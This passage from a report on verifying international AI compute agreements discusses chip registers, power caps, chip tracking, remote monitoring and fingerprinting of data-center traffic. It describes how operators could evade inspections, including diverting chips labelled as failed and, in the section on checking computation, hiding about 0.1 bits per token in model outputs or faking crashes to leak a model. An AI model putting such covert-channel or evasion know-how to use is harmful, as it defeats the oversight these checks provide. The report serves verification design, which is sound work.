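Inspectors can also check the number of reported failures, because an operator could log a working chip as broken in order to move it to a secret site. At Delta's rate, the 100,000-chip site would have about 111 failures in 90 days, and if chips fail independently, the number would seldom exceed 143 by chance. A report of 300 would need an explanation. A bad batch or a hotter building might account for it, and the manufacturer could say whether other customers had the same trouble.

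### Destroying removed chips

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires a destruction certificate, but the certificate is only useful if officials destroyed the right chip. An operator could hand over a worthless board with a copied label and keep the original running elsewhere.

If a chip still works, inspectors can prevent this by asking for attestation immediately before destruction and watching the chip until it reaches the shredder. This method works for nearly all retired chips. Some failed chips could also pass attestation, perhaps including the two that Delta's staff replaced for memory faults.

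Inspectors cannot use a chip's own electronic proof of identity if the chip will not start, so they would have to examine it by hand. They might also ask the manufacturer to compare the markings under the cover with its production records. They should do this before anyone destroys the chip.

### Chips that cannot answer

Attestation and signal-delay checks work only on chips with power and a network connection. Chips in a truck, a storeroom or a repair shop have neither, so an operator who wants to hide a working chip has good reason to claim it is in one of those places. Avellar and Grunewald note that location checks would not detect any diversion between export and installation.

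Different checks can cover different parts of this gap. The next table shows the estimated number of chips in each condition at the 100,000-chip site, assuming 5,000 spares, one delivery a week that takes a week to arrive, and a 14-day holding period for removed chips.

| Condition of the chip | Number at a time | Checks that could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Running in a rack | 100,000 | Attestation of every chip, with visits to a random sample of racks |
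| Spare, switched off | Up to 5,000 | Random requests to start a spare on the inspectors' test bench |
| New, in transit | 390 | Supplier's list, seals on the crates, and attestation on arrival |
| Retired but working, awaiting destruction | 770 | Attestation on removal, then a sealed storeroom with cameras |
| Failed, will not start | Up to 17 | Examination of every chip by hand, warranty records and watched destruction |

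Spares are the largest group, but operators can make them easy to check by keeping them installed and connected, which also speeds up recovery from failures.

Chips in transit are harder to check, because nobody can test them until they arrive. If an inspector or a trusted supplier sealed the crate, the seal shows whether someone has opened it since. The agreement could also set an arrival deadline for each shipment and count the chips toward the country's total while they travel. An operator would then gain nothing by reporting a running chip as "in transit", unless it also kept the chip off the supplier's list.

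Dead chips are the hardest to identify, but they are also the fewest. Inspectors who came every two weeks would have at most 17 to examine at Delta's rate and about 170 at ten times that rate, which they could still get through in a few days. If technicians removed a whole eight-chip server for every failure, about 138 chips would be waiting at Delta's rate, but seven out of eight would probably still work and could attest on a test bench.

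## Could verification rely on something that routine changes leave alone?

Registers, sampling and attestation all start from a list of equipment, and repairs and upgrades make that list outdated within a day. An agreement could instead limit a site's power supply, which changes slowly, or follow each chip from the factory to its destruction. Inspectors could also monitor sites remotely and visit when something looks wrong, or check what the chips compute and pay less attention to the chips themselves.

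### Power, cooling and floor space

A failed chip and its like-for-like replacement use about the same power, so thousands of repairs can leave a site's grid connection and cooling plant unchanged. Enlarging either takes construction work. An agreement could therefore cap a site's power, cooling or floor area without tracking the serial numbers of its chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests using information about a country's power grid to look for data centers missing from its declarations. The same information could help verify a cap on power.

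Outsiders can already estimate a site's power quite well. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers search satellite images for cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations. They count the cooling fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and convert the result into the power available to the computers. Seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure a permit document implied. Most estimates are rougher, and about 80% should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Inspectors on site could do better by reading the meters.

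Computing capacity is harder to infer from power, because it depends on the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment and a capacity of 818,000 H100-equivalents. Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene has about a fifth less power but a quarter more capacity.

A fixed power ceiling also allows more computing over time. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, which doubles computing per watt about every two years. Suppose the 100,000-chip site keeps its present power supply and each year gives a fifth of it to the newest chips. If the first new chips are 40% more efficient than H100s, and each later year's chips improve by another 40%, the site reaches 108,000 H100-equivalents after one year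 and about 306,000 after five. From then on, its capacity grows by 40% a year.

Negotiators could offset this by lowering the ceiling about 29% a year. But an operator that bought nothing new would have to switch off working chips every year, which few governments would accept.

Even a fixed ceiling on power would slow the largest projects considerably. According to Epoch AI, the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. If power stopped growing, computing capacity would grow only through efficiency gains, at 1.4-fold a year.

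Floor area is a weaker limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in roughly 2,000 square meters, and newer chips put more capacity into the same space.

A power ceiling would spare inspectors from tracking individual repairs. They would still need the part of the baseline that describes the building, including every source of electricity. Otherwise, an operator could power extra chips with on-site backup generators or gas turbines. If the agreement aims to limit H100-equivalents, inspectors would also need to know roughly how many chips of each model the site has.

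### Following chips from factory to destruction

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking AI chips and treating data centers as secondary, partly because small sites are hard to find and may be able to work together over slow links. A training run that needs 100,000 H100s might use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the run this way cost 30% more, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it.

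Most data centers also have little to do with AI. The same work cites an estimate that AI accounted for less than 20% of data centers' electricity use in 2024. Inspectors who visited every medium-sized site would waste much of their time, and governments would object to inspections of sites that run classified networks. AI chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and a single company makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

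Koopmanschap and Barten also report how many AI chips researchers can trace from public information. Of 20.2 million worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them but only 15% to particular sites. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for, still ten times as many as the example site has. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

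The 15% figure is out of date. It appears to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which counted about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites, so it was a share of computing capacity rather than of the number of chips. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

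That increase weakens the argument that data centers are hard to find, but mainly for large ones. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examining satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, but the result has a plausible physical explanation. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size, while one with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. More efficient chips make the problem worse. Ten megawatts, excluding power for cooling, would now run enough Rubin GPUs to match about 12,800 H100s at 16-bit precision or 28,000 at 8-bit.

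Chip tracking works well despite frequent hardware changes if the agreement caps a country's total capacity. Inspectors would keep one running total for the whole country, which would stay the same when an operator moved 5,000 H100s to another site, installed a spare or rearranged a server room. Five companies' records would also cover most of the world's AI computing capacity, since Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025.

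A limit on each site is harder to check with a chip register, because every delivery and removal needs an entry. The example site would need about 10,000 entries in 90 days. The register also would not record rewiring.

Each chip needs an identifier that is hard to copy. Harack and colleagues mention that, where occasional physical inspections are enough, inspectors could glue glitter to the chip and photograph the pattern. The flakes land at random, so the pattern would be hard to forge. Glitter would also help identify failed chips, which cannot prove their identity electronically, provided nobody could move it without damaging the pattern.

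A worldwide register could replace separate site records as the main record of who has which chips. Inspectors would still need an initial count of the roughly 20 million chips already in use, and they would have to visit randomly chosen sites to confirm that chips are where the register lists them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring both chips and data-center construction.

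### Monitoring continuously and inspecting anomalies

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University, examines how earlier treaties organized inspections, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties among many countries used inspectors from an international institution in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for two-country treaties. These institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

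They conclude from this that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate and rely first on continuous monitoring. A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with any information companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit when the data looked abnormal or a government asked them to, and would also make routine visits to the most important sites. Some abnormal readings would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

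The case for automatic inspections is persuasive, but the treaty data give only limited support to the rest. They show which methods negotiators chose, not how often each method detected cheating. An agreement between the United States and China alone would also resemble the two-country treaties, in which the parties mostly inspected each other.

Routine hardware changes also make it difficult to monitor data centers remotely. Andersson Sundén and colleagues' examples of remote monitoring include the IAEA's cameras and seals and a 337-facility network for detecting nuclear tests. If everyone complies, there should be no broken seals or nuclear explosions to detect. At a data center, however, chips arrive, fail and disappear from the network every day, so software has to separate suspicious changes from many ordinary ones.

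Power data would not reveal most small additions. The example site's servers can draw up to 127.5 megawatts. If the 60 unexplained chips in the earlier 90-day account each used as much power as an H100, they would add about 77 kilowatts, or 0.06% of that maximum. Adding 5,000 H100s would increase it by only 5%. Epoch AI puts a data center's average power use at 60% to 80% of its capacity, so an operator could plausibly attribute the increase to a busy month.

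Messages from the chips would be more precise. Harack and colleagues describe "liveness pings", in which a chip has to respond to an encrypted question every few seconds, leaving an operator little time to tamper with it unnoticed. But they warn that a missing response is not reliable evidence of tampering, because AI chips often need maintenance or fail completely. Salpekar and colleagues expect 80 failures a day at 100,000 GPUs. If each failure stopped a chip from responding, only about one a day would end in a replacement at Delta's rate. Inspectors could dismiss the other alerts only by comparing them with the operator's repair log.

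The settings for these alarms would also need frequent revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspection procedures to need continuous updating because the technology changes every 6 to 24 months. A single hardware refresh can change a site's normal power use and the number of chips that should respond.

Continuous monitoring would replace many scheduled visits and full counts, but the baseline would still be necessary. The software needs a count of the chips that should respond, and an inspector who arrives after an alarm needs a record to compare with the racks.

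### Checking what the chips compute

If an agreement limits training runs instead of hardware, inspectors might be able to check the computing work directly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data center. Devices on its outside connections would send inspectors only hashes of the traffic, much like the hashed register, and the operator would keep the full data. Inspectors would choose which hashes to check, and the operator would send the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the declared work to see whether it produced the same output. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

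The two sides would not have to trust each other's processors, because glass splitters in the optical fibers would give each side a copy of the signals to check that the device was working correctly. The device would also rewrite parts of each data packet and send packets on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise hide messages in the formatting or timing.

This would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, but the work could still take place. Some information could also leak out, because language models' answers vary slightly from one run to the next. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. An operator could also leak information by faking a hardware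 crash at a chosen point in an answer, but with about 96 failures a day, this would send only about 1,000 bits a day.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the complete device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

Harack and colleagues describe two broader schemes. One relies on confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data private and can prove which code a chip ran. The other uses hardware in the network to record hashes of the traffic. Both schemes use a data center in neutral territory, inspected by both sides, to test the operator's data against the agreement's rules without revealing it to the other side. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data-center computations today but could after five years of serious effort.

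Hardware changes would still matter, partly because inspectors need to know how much computing a site could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which an operator shows that its declared jobs used nearly all the available chip time, leaving too little for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the total with power meters and other sensors. With either method, an outdated equipment list can lead inspectors to misjudge the site's computing capacity.

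In the earlier 90-day account, the reported refresh added 7,397 H100-equivalents. If inspectors kept using the old total for another 90 days, they would not count this added capacity, which could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% of its rated speed. That is 23 times the size at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty prohibits a training run. Even the 60 unexplained chips could perform 4.6 × 10²³ operations in that time, less than half the prohibited amount but 46 times the level at which a training run needs approval.

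Upgrades also make it harder to rerun old jobs. Small differences in how chips round numbers can change a model's output, so repeating a job exactly requires the same hardware and software settings. If a site retires its H100s, the secure facility has to keep some working H100s for as long as inspectors can question the old records. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that software could imitate the old chips instead. In either case, the operator has to log which chip model ran each job.

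Repairs also create a physical risk, because a technician could bring in a hidden radio or network link along with a new part. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone is guarding against this. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to return when an operator wants to update equipment or replace failed hardware. They also consider dividing a site into enclosed pods of dozens to hundreds of chips, with monitoring equipment where data enters and leaves. An inspector might then have to watch every repair inside a pod, and they leave the cost of this an open question.

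At the example site, the disruption would probably be manageable. If each failed chip stopped a 72-chip pod for one day while staff waited for an inspector, the site would lose less than 0.1% of its computing time at Delta's failure rate and about 0.9% at ten times that rate. Work on cables and storage drives would add to these losses. The operator could avoid some visits by switching off dead chips and leaving them in place. Over five years, a pod would lose one or two chips at Delta's rate and about 15 at ten times that rate. Refresh would be easier, because replacing 4,931 chips in 90 days would mean exchanging about 68 whole pods, fewer than one a day.

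Checks on computation could therefore replace much of the detailed record of each chip's location and connections. Inspectors would still need an accurate count of chips by model and a verified building with no hidden connections. These checks also could not enforce a cap on capacity by themselves, since an operator could install more chips than the cap allows and use them only for permitted work.

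The methods least affected by routine hardware changes rely on people. Baker and colleagues list six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on AI, and three of them are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. An employee who knows about a secret training run can report it however often the servers have changed. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to ready but are unsure how well they would work, because much depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.
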